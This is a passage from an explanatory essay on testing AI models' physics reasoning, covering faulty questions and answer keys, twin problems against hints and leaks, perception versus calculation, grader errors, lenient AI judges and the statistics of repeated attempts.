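Most apparent errors on a physics test may not be the model's fault. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, experts examined 308 answers marked wrong on six well-known tests. In 194 cases the question or the official answer was faulty, in 95 the grader had rejected a correct answer, and only 19 were real errors. One question asked for the energy of a magnetic system without stating which of two common conventions it used, which give answers that differ by a factor of four.

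Giving the model the number usually doesn't fix a faulty question, so the model's wrong answer looks like missing knowledge. In the invented example, a person should therefore start by reading the six questions that the model got wrong both times.

Answer keys can also be too narrow. Li and colleagues replayed GPT-6.1's decisions that had been marked wrong in three simulated worlds and found that many were as good as the official ones. Among the errors GPT-6.1 made after reading every fact correctly, 34% were as good as the official decision in one world, 64% in another and 96% in the third. As a model improves, a larger share of its remaining "errors" comes from the key.

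The tester also has to decide in advance which result counts as the calculation. In one problem from the expert audit, GPT-5.6-Sol correctly found three factors, 48, 16 and 128, in all four attempts. The question asked for their sum, 192, but the model gave the sum of their reciprocals, about 0.09, every time. This looks like a gap between calculation and meaning if $K$ stands for the three factors, but it's an ordinary error if $K$ stands for the final number.

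Unstated expectations mostly affect the full task, where a model's failure to mention a conclusion proves little unless the conclusion clearly matters to the person asking. The overloaded balcony is a fair test because any sensible adviser would mention the overload. In *TPS-CalcBench*, every model scored lowest on stating and justifying assumptions, but the standard prompt asked only for the steps and the final answer with its units. Sonnet 4.5's score on this criterion rose from 0.92 to 1.61 with the seven-step prompt, so a good part of the original weakness was probably due to the standard prompt not asking for assumptions.

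### Hints, leaks and pictures

The question "Is this balcony overloaded?" practically gives away the answer. "Can the balcony carry the water?" is better, and the twin problem with the 5-tonne limit shows whether the model is comparing two numbers or following a hint. Results on the twin problems should appear alongside the gap between calculating a result and recognizing what it means, because a prompt can improve one while making the other worse.

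Twins also help against leaks, where a model has already seen the test items in training. A model that has memorized that the balcony collapses in the pool problem will get the 5-tonne version wrong. Changing the numbers and the story helps too. Zheng and colleagues tried to prevent leaks by putting all problems from the same textbook chapter in either the training set or the test set. This protects their own training experiments, but it can't help if a model's developer trained it on the whole textbook.

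A model can also fail by misreading a picture, so Tufino and colleagues coded its reading of the picture, its physics and its final choice separately. *AuDiR* (Wei, Ma and Chen, 2026) separated similar steps using recordings, by giving the model more information at each stage. In one type of question, the model has to work out a car's speed from the drop in the engine's pitch as it passes a microphone. Gemini 3.8 Flash answered 29% of 201 multiple-choice questions correctly from the recordings alone, where guessing would give 25%. It reached 31% when it also received the relevant rule, such as the Doppler formula. When the observations were added in words, such as the two pitches, it reached 98.5%, which shows that it could apply the rules very well but could hardly get the observations from the recordings.

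The same method would work for the drone that seemed to fly diagonally. A tester would tell the model that the drone flies at right angles to the boat, then check whether it gets the relative speed right. The description must include nothing else. Wei and colleagues found that some descriptions in earlier versions of their test stated the answer, and others left out something the model needed. Zheng and colleagues avoided this problem by excluding questions that require reading a figure.

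### Graders and repeats

A program can mark most of this test, because three of the four conditions end in a number, a yes or a no. It has to accept equivalent forms of the correct answer, though. One of the graders in the expert audit gave no credit for $P/(3\sqrt{6})$ because the official answer was written as $\sqrt{6}P/18$, which is equal to it.

The full task needs a reader to grade it, and AI readers can be far too generous. In a trial with three solutions, the AI judge for *TPS-CalcBench* gave an average of 92 out of 100 and a human expert 65. The trial itself has problems, such as an expert average of 2.22 for clear presentation on a scale that ends at 2. After Zheng and colleagues improved the judge's instructions, they compared it with an expert on 62 solutions, and the average differences almost disappeared. But on 7 of the 62, the judge and the expert still gave marks at opposite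 ends of the scale for at least one criterion.

Using several judges helps only if they don't share the same blind spots. *PhysElite* averages the marks of three AI judges. Pairs of these judges agreed 81 to 87% of the time, while two human experts agreed 95% of the time. How far one can trust an AI grader also depends strongly on the type of assessment (*LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, 2026). People should therefore mark a sample of the full-task replies themselves, without knowing which model wrote them. They can also check the judges with a canned reply, as in the student study, where a reply advising caution and a visit to a professional correctly scored zero.

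One attempt per item isn't enough to show both whether a model can draw the right conclusion and how often it does. On the corrected physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-5.6-Sol solved 91% at least once in four attempts but only 79% in an average attempt. The 91% is closer to what the model can do, but a user gets something closer to the 79%. A model that draws the right conclusion in only one of four attempts has the knowledge but fails to apply it in the other three.

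Repeating questions doesn't replace testing new situations, however. Four answers to each of 12 questions cover only 12 situations, but McNemar's test would treat them as 48 independent results. It's safer to use one result per item, such as the majority of an odd number of attempts, and then compare items. Twins and close variants of one story also provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated items. With 20 items instead of 180 and the same proportions, the range for the invented model's failed integration would be about −0.03 to 0.33, which includes zero, so we couldn't tell whether the model had a problem.
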